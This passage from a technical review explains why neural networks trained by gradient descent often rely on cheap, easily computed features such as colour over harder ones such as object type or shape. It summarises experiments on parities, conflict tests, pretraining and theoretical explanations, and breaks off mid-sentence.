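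The researchers trained another 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three colour channels. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects and found rare behaviours that depended only on the seed. Two agents did not prefer the white line to a yellow one, apparently because they ignored the blue channel. One agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well, as it would if it relied on the blue channel.

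With this input format, reading one channel takes less computation than detecting yellow, which requires combining channels. If each pixel were instead encoded as hue, saturation and brightness, the hue would be a single number. When two channels are equally predictive and take equally little computation to read, as is nearly true of red and green here, the random seed can determine which one the agent uses. Agents in other settings could still prefer colour over shape, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek expect this of more complex agents that learn from images.

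The effect of a format also depends on the network. Suppose someone rearranges the pixels of every fruit photograph in the same random order. Average colour remains exactly as easy to compute, because the average weights every pixel equally. The outline becomes much harder to compute for a convolutional network, which detects patterns among neighbouring pixels. It becomes no harder for a fully connected network with random initial weights, because its design doesn't encode which pixels were neighbours.

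### The learner

Paren compared two common kinds of network on parities that depend on half of the input bits. One was a multilayer perceptron, which consists of fully connected layers and receives all the bits at once. The other was a Transformer, the design behind most language models, which receives the bits as a sequence and learns which positions to use.

With 8,000 training examples and 10,000 training steps, both the perceptron and the Transformer reliably learned parities on 16-bit inputs. With 80,000 examples and the same number of steps, the perceptron learned parities on up to 22 bits, but the Transformer's accuracy fell to 74% on 16 bits and to chance on 18. When every example was new, the Transformer was at chance even on 12 bits.

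Training time accounted for part of the difference. When Paren increased the number of steps in proportion to the data, the Transformer learned a 20-bit parity from 240,000 examples. Larger datasets still slowed the Transformer down on the parities it had only partly learned.

The Transformer did relatively better when the feature was noisy (predicted the label only some of the time). The perceptron often memorised the noisy examples instead of learning the parity. In another test, Paren combined five features, ranging from a 4-bit parity that was right 60% of the time to a 12-bit parity that was always right. With 8,000 examples, the best Transformer reached about 78% accuracy, far above any perceptron, but the perceptrons were ahead with more data. Extra bits therefore add more difficulty than noise does for a Transformer, but less for a perceptron.

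These results compare two whole training set-ups, so they cannot show that the Transformer's architecture alone is responsible for the difference. At the same width setting, the Transformers had about 35 times as many parameters, and they were trained with a different learning rate and different regularisation (methods that discourage memorising). The difference was also slight in datasets with only two features, where both kinds of network learned to use the best available feature once they had 80,000 examples.

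In another comparison, *Trapped by simplicity* (Peters, Deng and colleagues, 2026), Transformers tolerated noise better on some functions than LSTMs, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time. The researchers corrupted the input bits during training and tested whether the networks had learned the function that gives the right labels for clean inputs. The Transformers succeeded on a selection of parities and majority votes over a few bits, while the LSTMs failed with even modest noise. But the Transformers usually failed on random functions of a few bits. For such functions, the best predictor from noisy inputs tends to be simpler than the true function, meaning that flipping one bit changes its output less often, and the Transformers learned this simpler function instead.

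A smaller change to the learner can also affect how much it relies on a feature. Hermann and colleagues trained networks on artificial data with two equally predictive features, one amplified much more than the other. Networks with only linear units relied on the amplified feature about as much as an ideal classifier would. Networks with ReLU or tanh units relied on it more than an ideal classifier would, and in a related experiment this excess reliance grew as the researchers added layers.

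### What the network has already computed

Developers now *pretrain* most networks on a large general dataset and then *fine-tune* them, which means training them further on a specific task. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights instead of random ones, so the network can read features from the representation that pretraining produced. The relevant measure of a feature's difficulty is then the extra computation needed to get it from that representation.

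One way to measure the remaining effort is the description length introduced in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). The experimenter trains a classifier on a growing set of examples to predict the feature, and at each stage uses it to encode the next batch of labels. Encoding a label takes −log₂ p bits if the classifier gave it probability p. The fewer examples the classifier needs to learn the feature, the shorter the total description length.

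In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) used this measure to predict which of two features a fine-tuned language model would rely on. Their set-up has the same structure as the fruit example, with "lime" as the intended feature and "green" as the proxy. Limes have both features, red apples have neither, and green apples have only the proxy, so green apples are the counterexamples to using colour.

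Lovering and colleagues built 20 datasets for separating grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, each with an intended feature and a proxy. In one, the intended feature was agreement between subject and verb, and the proxy was a singular noun just before the verb. They varied the share of counterexamples in each dataset from 0 to 50% and recorded the smallest share at which the model became almost perfect (an F-score above 0.99). They then compared this share with the proxy's description length divided by that of the intended feature. Models needed fewer counterexamples when the intended feature was easier to extract relative to the proxy, with a rank correlation of −0.82 for the language model BERT and −0.67 for another, T5. When the intended feature was easier to extract than the proxy, T5 used it even with no counterexamples in the training data.

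They also trained small LSTMs from scratch on 200,000 sequences of ten numbers, where the proxy was whether the number 2 appeared. When the intended feature was whether the number 1 appeared, its description length was about 0.3 kilobits, close to the proxy's, and 200 counterexamples were enough to eliminate the errors. When the intended feature was whether the first and last numbers matched, its description length was about 398 kilobits, and the network kept making errors even when counterexamples made up a large part of the data. The fruit dataset also has 200 counterexamples, the green apples. By analogy, whether they are enough could depend on whether the network can extract object type about as easily as colour.

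This evidence is correlational. Lovering and colleagues note that they did not change how extractable a feature was and then observe the effect on the same model's behaviour.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, came closer to doing so with images. They trained ResNet-18, a small image network, to tell dogs from cats in a dataset where 95% of the cats and 5% of the dogs were dark. They also scored how readily gradient descent would move the network towards a given labelling of the images. When the network started from random weights, a labelling that counted only dark cats as cats scored higher than the correct labelling, and the network's answers on test images depended more on it. With the same dataset but a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that includes dogs and cats, the correct labelling scored higher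 and the answers depended more on that.

ImageNet pretraining did not stop the same network from relying on the background when it classified birds in a task where 95% of the training photographs showed waterbirds over water or land birds over land. On test images, the pretrained network recognised 93% of waterbirds over water but only 47% of those over land. Pretraining makes particular features easier to learn, but a new task may depend on others.

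Studies of shape and texture also suggest that the features a network uses depend on its task and its earlier training. With satellite and aerial images, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* found that ImageNet pretraining made networks slightly more dependent on shape and less dependent on texture and colour, but with one set of medical images it made them more dependent on texture. *Learning More by Seeing Less* (2025) pretrained networks on line drawings before fine-tuning them on colour photographs, and the networks then chose by shape more often in tests where shape and texture conflicted. The pretraining task also matters. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) found that a simple classifier could generally read shape cues more easily from image Transformers trained to fill in hidden parts of images than from those trained to name objects,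 although one object-naming model did well.

Pretraining can also make a feature harder for a later task to use. Hermann and Lampinen found that when a network did not use a feature for classification, training made the feature harder to read than in the untrained network. This happened even to some features that predicted the label perfectly. The features were often still partly readable, so a later task could recover them, but with more work.

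### What else the task requires

A task can reduce the extra computation a feature needs by requiring some of the same computation for another purpose. If a robot has to grasp the fruit as well as name it, its network must find the outline anyway, so telling an apple from a lime takes less additional work. In the maze, by contrast, the reward depended only on reaching the line, so any method of finding it would work.

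This effect can be large for the parity of 20 hidden bits among 40, where a partly correct choice of positions normally gets no reward. Suppose the task also rewards the network for computing the parity of 19 of the 20 positions, and the network has learned to do so. It then only has to find the missing position among the remaining 21, instead of the right set of 20 among 138 billion. Learning the 19-bit parity is itself very hard unless the task also rewards even shorter parities. Paren cites work by Emmanuel Abbe and others on this "staircase" structure, in which each part of a function builds on a part that is already learnable. For two-layer networks and functions of a few bits, such a structure is necessary, and nearly sufficient, for gradient descent to learn the function efficiently.

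The amount of data and the tolerance for error determine whether a rough substitute is good enough. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) gives an example that also uses parity. A learner gets either the raw input bits or a noisy copy of the correct label. Suppose there are 40 input bits and the copy is wrong 10% of the time. A learner that uses the copy is 90% accurate from the start and never improves. With somewhat more than 40 examples, a learner that applies Gaussian elimination to the raw bits is almost certain to be perfect. The copy is therefore better only when examples are scarce, but if the task tolerates 10% errors, the learner never needs the raw bits.

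Colour is a similarly imperfect predictor of object type, wrong for 2% of the fruit photographs. In a sample of 100 photographs, a network would see about two green apples, which is very little evidence about how green apples differ from limes. It would see 200 in all 10,000 photographs.

### Putting the dependencies together

A single schema can summarise these points. It is not an established definition, but it combines elements of the published measures:

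C(f; ε, D, R, V) = min { cost(g) : g in V and P[g(R(x)) = f(x)] ≥ 1 − ε }

Here x is an input drawn from the distribution D, and R(x) is the representation from which the computation starts. For an untrained network, R(x) is the raw input. V is the set of predictors that the learner can find with its data and training time, and cost(g) is the computation that a predictor g needs to get from R(x) to its prediction. The cost of feature f is the least extra computation that a predictor in V needs to predict f with accuracy 1 − ε, or infinite if no predictor in V is accurate enough.

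The set V comes from the usable information of Xu and colleagues, and the tolerance ε comes from Whitney and colleagues. Their *ε sample complexity* is the smallest number of examples a given learning algorithm needs to bring the expected loss down to ε. A second measure adds up the loss above ε as the number of examples grows. Both measure how much learning is needed, while the schema counts the operations of the finished predictor and includes learning only through V. A different choice of cost(g) would give a different version of the schema.

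The tolerance is necessary because without it, an unusable feature can look easy to compute. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2020) measured description lengths for language models pretrained on different amounts of text, and separated the part that describes the classifier from the part that describes its errors. The classifier's part was generally shortest for models with no pretraining, because the classifier could barely learn the features. A fixed ε would exclude such a classifier.

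Suppose a pretrained network turns each fruit photograph into 512 numbers, and that one weighted sum of these numbers separates apples from limes whatever their colour, while another gives the average colour. The extra computation for each feature is then as follows.

| Feature and required accuracy | From raw pixels | From the 512 pretrained values |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour | About 8,000 additions | About 500 multiplications |
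| Object type, 98% on the training source | About 8,000 additions | About 500 multiplications |
| Object type, 99.9% on the training source | Unknown, millions of multiplications in known networks | About 500 multiplications |
| Object type, 99.9% on green fruit only | Unknown, millions of multiplications in known networks | About 500 multiplications |

Predicting object type from raw pixels with 98% accuracy takes no more computation than identifying colour, because the colour rule is that accurate. Nearly all the computation needed for perfect accuracy goes towards the last 2%. On green fruit alone, the colour rule is no better than guessing, so even modest accuracy requires a different feature.

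When the network starts from the pretrained values, colour and object type require the same amount of additional computation, so a preference for easy-to-compute features gives no reason to expect the network to use colour. Object type is also more predictive. The network still performs millions of multiplications on every photograph to compute object type, but it performs them whichever feature the final layer uses, so they no longer make colour easier to use.

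## Experiments in which cheap and expensive features compete

A network can reach 98% accuracy on the fruit photographs by computing only average colour, but a trained network might also learn other features. To find out whether it does, researchers train networks on datasets in which they control how well each feature predicts the label, then run a conflict test.

### Equally predictive features

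Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, adapted a card-sorting test from neuroscience. Each image showed one simple object on a black background, and the objects varied in colour, shape, size and orientation. In the training data these four features always varied together, so a network could get every training label right from any one of them. For example, every object in class 1 might be a small red triangle at one angle, and every object in class 2 a larger green square at another.

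The test images contained every combination of the features. For each feature, the researchers calculated how often the network's answer matched the class that this feature indicated. With three classes, a network that uses only colour scores 100% for colour and 33.3% for shape, because colour and shape indicate the same class in a third of the combinations.

All three kinds of network relied on colour far more than on any other feature. A fully connected network and a Vision Transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, scored close to 100% for colour and 33.3% for every other feature. ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, relied on colour less heavily and also responded to size, shape and orientation, in that order. The ranking varied little across ten random initialisations. When the researchers removed colour from the competing features, the networks relied most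 on size.

Scimeca and colleagues repeated the test on photographs of faces in which ethnicity, gender and age predicted the label equally well. Networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, which the researchers attribute to the ease of detecting skin colour. This evidence is weaker because the dataset labels ethnicity, not skin colour. The three features together also did not account for the networks' perfect accuracy on images like the training ones, so the networks were probably also using an unlabelled feature.

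Shah and colleagues built a dataset in which the ranking of features by difficulty follows from a definition, whereas the ranking of colour, size and shape rests on intuition. They used their measure of simplicity, the number of flat pieces in the decision boundary. Each input had 50 coordinates. A single cut separated the two classes on the first coordinate, and the classes occupied five alternating bands on each of the other 49. Any one coordinate was enough to determine the label. The researchers also rotated the data at random so that no single input number stood out.

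After training, they shuffled the values of a coordinate among the test examples, which destroys its connection with the label but leaves its overall distribution unchanged. Shuffling the simple coordinate reduced performance to chance, while shuffling all 49 banded coordinates at once changed no predictions and barely changed the networks' raw output scores. This happened in fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. A wide fully connected network ignored the banded coordinates even when there were 249 of them and only one simple coordinate.

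The networks could learn the banded coordinates. When Shah and colleagues deleted the simple coordinate and trained on the same number of examples, the networks reached 100% accuracy using the others. The simple feature's presence had kept them from learning the rest.

One well-known experiment uses images that each stack a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset on top of a small photograph from the CIFAR-10 dataset. A zero always appears with a car, and a one always appears with a truck. Four standard image networks, including ResNet-50, learned to classify these images perfectly using only the digit. Replacing the photograph with one from the other class did not change their answers. Yet GoogLeNet, one of the four, could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

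That figure also shows that the two halves were not quite equally useful, since the digits gave 100%. Besides being easier to compute, the digits are more conspicuous than the photographs because they are white strokes on a plain black background. The banded data are therefore better evidence about simplicity itself, but the digit images show that the effect extends to standard architectures.

Shah and colleagues then tried two common ways of making networks more reliable. The first was an *ensemble*, which combines the predictions of several networks trained independently. The networks all learned the simplest feature instead of different ones, so the ensemble didn't use the complex features either. The second was *adversarial training*, which trains a network on inputs that have been slightly altered to make it fail. This should push a network to use many features, because an attacker would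 then have to change all of them. Fully connected networks trained this way became somewhat harder to fool but still used none of the complex features.

When a network had no adversarial training, the same small alteration made it fail on many images. For DenseNet-121, another of the four image networks, 99.3% of such an alteration was in the digit half of the image.

### When the easier feature is less reliable

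When two features predict the labels equally well, a network's preference for one doesn't affect its accuracy until the data change. In the fruit example, though, colour is slightly less predictive than object type even on the training data, so a network that uses only colour is slightly less accurate. Several experiments have tested whether such a difference in accuracy is enough to change what a network learns.

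Shah and colleagues made their simple coordinate uninformative for 10% of examples. Guessing is right half the time on those, so a network using only that coordinate could reach at most 95% accuracy. Each of the other coordinates now had seven bands and still determined the label completely. Six fully connected networks of different sizes scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on new data. Shuffling the simple coordinate reduced their accuracy to chance, so they were using no other coordinate. A search over four training settings, including the learning rate, did not change this result.

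Accuracy on the training data was between 98.4% and 99.9%, which is higher than the simple coordinate alone allows. The networks must have fitted most of the remaining training examples in a way that did not generalize, although any of the banded coordinates would have explained all of them. So a lack of pressure from the training loss cannot fully explain why the networks ignored the better features.

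Hermann and Lampinen found a similar result with 32-bit inputs. Half of the bits carried a feature that a single linear layer could extract, and the other half carried one that required computing XOR, the two-bit version of parity. The harder feature matched the label 90% of the time, and they varied how often the easier one did. A five-layer network relied more on the easier feature even when it matched the label only 80% of the time.

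An ideal classifier would use only the harder feature at that point. If the two features make their errors independently, they disagree on 26% of inputs, with the harder one right on 18% of all inputs and the easier one on 8%. The 256 training examples were enough for the network to learn the harder feature, an XOR, since it relied on that feature when the easier one predicted little.

Hermann and colleagues measured this trade-off more systematically. They generated pairs of numbers, an intended or "core" feature and a shortcut, and embedded each pair in an input of 100 numbers. The core feature predicted the label 90% of the time. They varied how often the shortcut predicted the label and how strongly it appeared in the input (its amplification), then tested each trained network on a 30-by-30 grid of combinations of the two features.

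Their measure of reliance is +1 if the network's answers follow only the shortcut and −1 if they follow only the core feature. Some reliance on the shortcut is justified, because it does carry information. They therefore subtract the reliance of an ideal classifier:

shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the ideal classifier

When both features were 90% predictive, the networks preferred the more amplified one. With enough amplification, they preferred the shortcut even when it was less predictive. One network used as an illustration had a shortcut bias of 0.53. The increase in bias with depth, mentioned earlier, came from an experiment in which the shortcut was 64 times as strong as the core feature but only 85% predictive.

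Amplification does not change the amount of computation, so these results show only a preference for the more available feature. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave the core feature more nesting than the shortcut, so recovering it took more computation. This also increased the bias toward the shortcut, and the result is more relevant to features like object type.

They also varied availability in images by changing how much of the picture a feature filled. They drew a circle and a square whose colours each predicted the label, and trained a ResNet-18 to classify the pictures. The network relied more on whichever shape was larger. With a size ratio of four, it relied too much on the larger shape even when that shape was less predictive.

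Size could also explain why networks so often rely on backgrounds. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18 to distinguish waterbirds from land birds in photographs where the type of bird predicted the label with 99% accuracy. They then varied how well the background predicted it. As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose on photographs where bird and background agreed and fell where they conflicted, by much more than an ideal classifier's would have. Enlarging the bird, or removing patches or colour from the background, improved accuracy on the conflicting photographs. These edits changed the background's availability directly, so they are better evidence of causation than a correlation between background and errors would be.

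All of these datasets were at least partly artificial. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in existing image collections, including tissue slides, fabrics and ground surfaces. They split each image into components ranging from coarse patterns, such as shading across the whole picture, to fine detail. Then they removed the coarsest components from both the training and test images and trained networks from scratch.

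Removing information from the images raised accuracy by up to 10% on test data from the same source as the training data, which suggests that the networks had not been making the best use of their data. ResNet-50 improved from 84% to 88% on the tissue slides, but the gain was only 0.6% on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of objects and animals. The gains were larger when the test images differed from the training images. When the researchers added artificial fog, which mainly alters coarse patterns, removing the coarsest components raised accuracy by up to 40%.

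Two of the six specialised collections, galaxies and satellite images, fit the pattern less well. For these, removing coarse components lowered accuracy on ordinary images by about 1% but raised it on corrupted images by 3% to 7%. The coarse patterns were useful, and relying on them heavily was a problem only when corruption disturbed them.

As with the striped patterns, a network can compute either a coarse or a fine component as a single weighted sum of pixels, but the coarse components have much more contrast, which amplifies them. After removing the coarse components, the researchers also rescaled the images, which strengthened the remaining detail. The results therefore confirm on real data that a more available feature can displace a more predictive one, but they do not show how much of the effect comes from how easy the features are to compute.

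### Features that a network represents but does not use

A network that ignores a feature in a conflict test may still represent it. Whether the network represents the feature matters for correcting the network later.

Hermann and Lampinen trained networks on 32-bit inputs and found that the last hidden layer mostly lacked the harder feature when the network wasn't using it. They could read the easier feature from that layer even when it had no relation to the label, but they could reliably read the harder one only when the network was using it. A nonlinear classifier did not read the harder feature much better than a linear one.

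In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) trained a small fully connected network on the stacked digits and photographs. Ordinary training gave the same result as in the original experiment. Swapping the digits raised the error rate to nearly 100%, while swapping the photographs had no effect.

Yunis then trained the network in repeated rounds on the same data. After each round, he identified the three strongest directions in each weight matrix and prevented later rounds from using them. The network gradually lost the ability to read the digits easily and began to use the photographs. In late rounds, swapping the photographs caused errors on more than 70% of images. Errors on ordinary held-out images also increased, because the photographs are harder to classify. These results are consistent with Shah and colleagues' finding that networks learn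 the complex feature when the simple one is deleted entirely.

Yunis also tested how much information about the photographs the hidden layers contained. A linear classifier that read the hidden layers of five networks from early rounds could tell cars from trucks 65.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For networks from late rounds, the figure was 69.3%, with an uncertainty of 3.9 percentage points. So the early networks carried some information about the photographs that had no effect on their answers. How much they had learned is less clear, because Yunis warns that the accuracies are probably inflated by the size of the classifier, which was nearly as large as the original network.

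Easy features can dominate a representation even when they don't compete with hard features for the same label. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) removed this competition by training networks to predict two unrelated features through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of one input bit, and the hard feature was the parity of four others. The networks learned both perfectly.

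The researchers then measured how much of the variation in the last hidden layer each feature explained, and the easy feature explained far more. Its share kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while the network was learning the hard feature. A plot of the two main directions of variation showed two clusters that corresponded to the easy feature, with no visible trace of the hard one.

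Part of the gap came from the order of learning. When the researchers taught the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but did not close. Another part arose because a network can represent parity in many ways, for example through intermediate results that do not correspond to the answer. Once the researchers counted every pattern of the four relevant bits, the gap disappeared in networks that had learned the hard feature first.

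A feature's share of the variation therefore does not measure how much a network depends on it. Lampinen and colleagues confirmed this by changing the hidden values. They could flip the network's answer for one feature without affecting its answer for the other, and flipping the answer for the hard feature took a smaller change than flipping the one for the easy feature. A researcher who examined only the most prominent patterns in the hidden layer would miss a feature that the network computes without error.

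The results for images were less consistent. The researchers trained networks to report an object's colour, texture and shape separately. Colour dominated the later layers of plain convolutional networks, as expected. In ResNets, which have connections that let information skip layers, shape dominated, even though these networks learned colour fastest and shape slowest. When each picture contained three objects and each question had only two possible answers, colour and texture were more prominent than shape in the ResNets too. Learning speed therefore poorly predicts how prominent a feature will be in a network's representation.

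Fel and colleagues extracted 10,000 features from a ResNet-50 network trained on ordinary photographs and estimated how much each contributed to the network's scores for the possible answers. After one pass through the training data, there was no clear relation between a feature's complexity and its importance. After 90 passes, the important features were mostly simple. More complex features also tended to appear later in training, with a correlation of about 0.5.

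The pattern does not prove that the network favored features that were already simple, because training lowered the complexity scores of the features it relied on most. The study also covers only features that the network learned, because the researchers extracted them from its hidden layer after training. It therefore provides evidence about how a network ranks the features it has, but not about which useful features it missed.

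### The dispute over texture and shape

In a widely cited 2018 experiment on images whose shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50 usually classified the images by texture, while people classified them by shape. A natural explanation is that texture is easier to compute, because a small patch of skin is enough to identify it, whereas an outline extends across the whole object.

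Hermann and Lampinen's results already make that explanation doubtful. In their artificial images, shape was easier than texture to read from an untrained network, and trained networks favored shape when the two competed. If texture were always the easier feature, the networks should have favored it there too.

An alternative explanation is that the training data favoured texture. Networks trained on ImageNet are usually shown random crops of the photographs, which can be small. A crop from a picture of a cat may contain plenty of fur but no recognisable outline. Across many such crops, texture predicts the label more reliably than shape does, and a network that relies on texture is responding to how well it predicts the label. Hermann and Lampinen cite two studies that reduced this reliance by altering the training images differently.

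The test images may also have favoured texture. Hermann and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which Tartaglini and others used conflict images with texture covering both the object and the background. As the researchers faded the background, networks increasingly classified by shape. Texture had been more available in those images partly because it covered more of each image.

What a network learns depends on both the data and the network's inductive biases, and neither can be ranked above the other, because fixing only one leaves almost any result possible. Many different functions fit any given dataset, and the network's biases determine which one it learns. The same network will also learn very different functions from different data.

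Amplifying a feature caused excess reliance on it in networks with ReLU units but not in linear ones, so someone who studied only one kind of network would misjudge the importance of amplification. Similarly, an experiment can measure the effect of changing the image crops for a particular network, or of changing the network for particular crops, but neither result shows which matters more in general.

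The evidence on cropping does refute the narrower claim that convolutional networks have a fixed preference for texture. More recently, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* also found no inherent preference for texture. The study suppressed one feature at a time and measured how much accuracy the network lost, instead of forcing a choice between two features. Networks trained on everyday photographs depended most on shape, especially local shape. Networks for medical images relied more evenly on the different features, including colour, and those for satellite and aerial images were highly sensitive to texture.

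This method also has a weakness, acknowledged in the study, because no edit removes all of an image's texture while leaving its shape intact, or the reverse. The losses in accuracy therefore do not correspond exactly to single features. Still, a reliance on local shape would fit a preference for features that need only a small part of the image, since an ear or a paw can be recognised from less of the picture than a whole cat.

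As noted earlier, the supposed texture in the original type of test can also contain parts of the object's outline. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* gives examples of this problem.

The usual score can also be based on very few answers without showing it. Suppose one network, shown 1,000 conflict images, gives 400 answers that match the shape and 600 that match the texture. A second network, shown the same images, gives 4 shape answers and 6 texture answers, and its other 990 answers match neither. Both have a shape bias of 40%, although the second network has barely recognised anything.

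Conflict tests remain useful for comparing networks on the same images. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) tested networks on small photographs that combined the shape of one class with the texture of another. Standard networks mostly predicted the class that matched the texture, while networks also trained with guidance from language predicted the class that matched the shape much more often. Both saw the same images, so the difference must come from the networks and their training. The result doesn't show whether the standard networks responded to texture alone, because it comes from the kind of test that the other studies criticise.

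Texture is therefore a poor example of networks using a feature because it is easy to compute. The experiments with banded coordinates and XOR are much stronger evidence that this happens, because the researchers built the difference in difficulty into the data.

### Larger pretrained models

When two features are about equally predictive but one is much easier to extract, small networks trained from scratch rely mainly on the easier one, and sometimes on nothing else. They can continue to do so when it is 5 or 10 percentage points less predictive. This preference is well established. Different research groups have found it with several architectures and definitions of difficulty, although its size varies. When the features are similar in difficulty, the outcomes can be mixed, as they were with the maze agents.

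The evidence about large pretrained models is more limited. Hermann and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet were still sensitive to the availability of the background in the bird photographs. Şirin and colleagues tested five larger models by keeping their weights fixed and training a linear layer on top. On photographs of ground surfaces, removing coarse patterns improved the accuracy of DINOv2, which has 86 million parameters, by up to 1.5%. Removing the first few components did not change the accuracy of DINOv3, which has 840 million parameters. This suggests the larger model had been making better use of fine detail.

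Size alone does not explain the differences, however. CLIP, a model with 151 million parameters that learned from images and their captions, lost accuracy sharply when the researchers removed the coarse patterns. The two models for tissue slides had 300 and 307 million parameters. One, Hibou-L, kept its accuracy of about 90% without the first few coarse components, while the other, CONCH, started at 82% and fell sharply. CONCH and CLIP both learned from text as well as images, and Şirin and colleagues suggest that training on captions favors models that detect broad properties of a picture.

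A fall in accuracy is also harder to interpret for the pretrained models than for the small networks. The researchers retrained the small networks from scratch on the altered images, so those networks could learn from the remaining detail. In the pretrained models, only the final layer could adapt. CLIP may have failed because it had never learned to use fine detail, or because the altered images were unlike those it had learned from.

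A direct test would require researchers to control the predictivity and difficulty of two features throughout pretraining. None of these studies did that with a large model. It would be expensive, and a feature's difficulty would change during training as the model learned other things that made the feature easier to compute.

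## Why gradient descent settles on the cheap feature

The loss function does not penalise computation. In the fruit example, a network that recognises the fruit has a lower loss than one that uses only colour, so a procedure that always found the lowest loss would never stop at colour. Researchers have offered five explanations of why training often stops there, based on the number of parameter settings that compute each function, the speed of learning, the gradient that remains once one feature works, the margins that the loss rewards, and the number of bits needed to describe a model and its errors.

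### Simple functions fill more of the parameter space

Many settings of a network's parameters compute the same function. If simple functions have far more settings than complex ones, a training procedure that stops at any setting that fits the data will probably stop at a simple function. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis made this argument in 2018. They drew parameters at random, recorded which function the network computed, and found that the probabilities obeyed a bound of the form

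P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where P(f) is the probability that random parameters compute the function f, K(f) is an estimate of its description length, and a and b are constants.

An informal argument shows why. Suppose a network's parameters take up a million bits, and computing a certain function requires particular values for only 100 of them. The other bits can be anything, so about one parameter setting in 2¹⁰⁰ computes the function. A function that requires particular values for 120 bits has about a million times fewer settings. Training data rule out functions that don't fit, but they don't change the ratio of settings between any two functions that do.

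Mingard, Rees and colleagues tested the argument on functions of seven bits in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023). Nearly all of the 2¹²⁸ such functions are complex, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. In a standard ten-layer network, the bias towards simple functions cancelled this growth, so random parameters produced each level of complexity about equally often. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, the version published in 2025, describes the cancellation as exact.

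They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the 64 training labels, and a learner that chose among them at random did no better than guessing. The trained networks did much better when the target function was simple, and the function they found most often was usually simpler than the target.

To test whether the bias toward simple functions was responsible, the researchers weakened it by drawing the initial weights from a wider range. With random parameters, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. Yet the trained networks now made many more errors on simple targets and usually found functions more complex than the target. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the bias and observed the effect.

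Gradient descent does not draw parameters at random, so the argument also depends on gradient descent and random sampling giving similar results. Mingard and colleagues found that they did on the seven-bit functions. They predicted how complex the trained networks' functions would be by combining the probabilities from random parameters with the chance that a function of each complexity fits the data. The predictions matched the main trends for several targets and training set sizes. They add that gradient descent may still contribute biases of its own.

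Scimeca and colleagues applied the argument to features that compete. Using images of simple objects, they estimated each feature's complexity as the number of parameters in the smallest ResNet-20 that could learn it with less than 1% training error. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. Orientation needed more than the 273,000 parameters of the largest network they tried. When all four features predicted the label, ResNet-20 relied on them in the same order, most on colour and least on orientation.

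They also looked at how much of the parameter space leads to each feature. They made random changes to the weights of a network that used shape, size or orientation, then retrained it on images where all the features agreed. The larger the changes, the more the retrained network used colour. A network that already used colour kept using it even after large changes. These tests explore only a few directions in a very high-dimensional space, and they rank shape ahead of size, whereas the networks preferred size to shape.

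The argument also applies only indirectly to the fruit photographs, because it compares functions that fit every training label, and the colour rule gets the 200 green apples wrong. The comparison is therefore between object type and colour plus a memorised list of exceptions. Specifying which 200 of the 5,200 green photographs show apples takes about 1,200 bits. If recognising fruit takes less than 1,200 bits more than recognising colour, counting parameter settings favours object type.

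### Networks learn easy features first

Counting settings ignores the path that training takes. For very wide networks, theorists can describe that path with the *neural tangent kernel*, which measures how much a gradient step on one example changes the output on another. The kernel's eigenvectors are patterns of output across the training set, and under squared loss the network learns each pattern independently. Lim and colleagues give the standard formula for how much of the initial error along pattern i remains after training for a time t:

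remaining fraction = e^(−ηλᵢt)

Here η is the learning rate and λᵢ is the pattern's eigenvalue. A pattern with an eigenvalue 64 times as large reaches the same accuracy in 1/64 of the time.

Easy features often have large eigenvalues. Rahaman and colleagues, among others, found that networks learn low-frequency functions before high-frequency ones. Average colour probably has a lower frequency than object type, so a network should learn colour first.

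Lim and colleagues worked out the eigenvalues for a linear network trained on data that form clusters. A pattern's eigenvalue rises with the share of examples in its cluster and with the cluster's distance from zero. If 95% of waterbirds appear over water, the photographs that follow this rule form large clusters, and the network learns from them first.

They also found that large clusters keep their influence after training has finished. When the cluster centres are at right angles to each other, the size of the weight that the trained network gives to cluster k is

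w_k = π_k m_k / (σ² + π_k m_k²)

where π_k is the cluster's share of the examples, m_k is its distance from zero, and σ² is the average variance within clusters. Suppose every m_k is 1. If σ² is also 1, a cluster with 45% of the examples gets a weight of 0.31 and one with 5% gets 0.05. If σ² is only 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83. The scatter within clusters therefore sustains the imbalance, and training for longer does not remove it.

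Experiments with nonlinear networks are consistent with this. In one, a patch in the corner of a digit image predicted the label. When Lim and colleagues enlarged the patch from 1 pixel to 49, the kernel became better aligned with it. For photographs of birds and faces, the kernel was better aligned with a shortcut labelling than with the correct one. However, the researchers had chosen the shortcut labellings by inspecting the trained network's predictions, so some agreement was likely.

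The formulas for linear networks explain a preference for features that are common or large. They don't explain a preference for features that are easy to compute, since a linear network computes every feature with one weighted sum. The link to computation comes from nonlinear networks, where frequency affects how fast the network learns.

### One feature eight times as large as another

A model with two weights shows how speed can determine the final result. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let each input consist of two numbers, 8y and y. Either number alone determines the label. A linear model outputs

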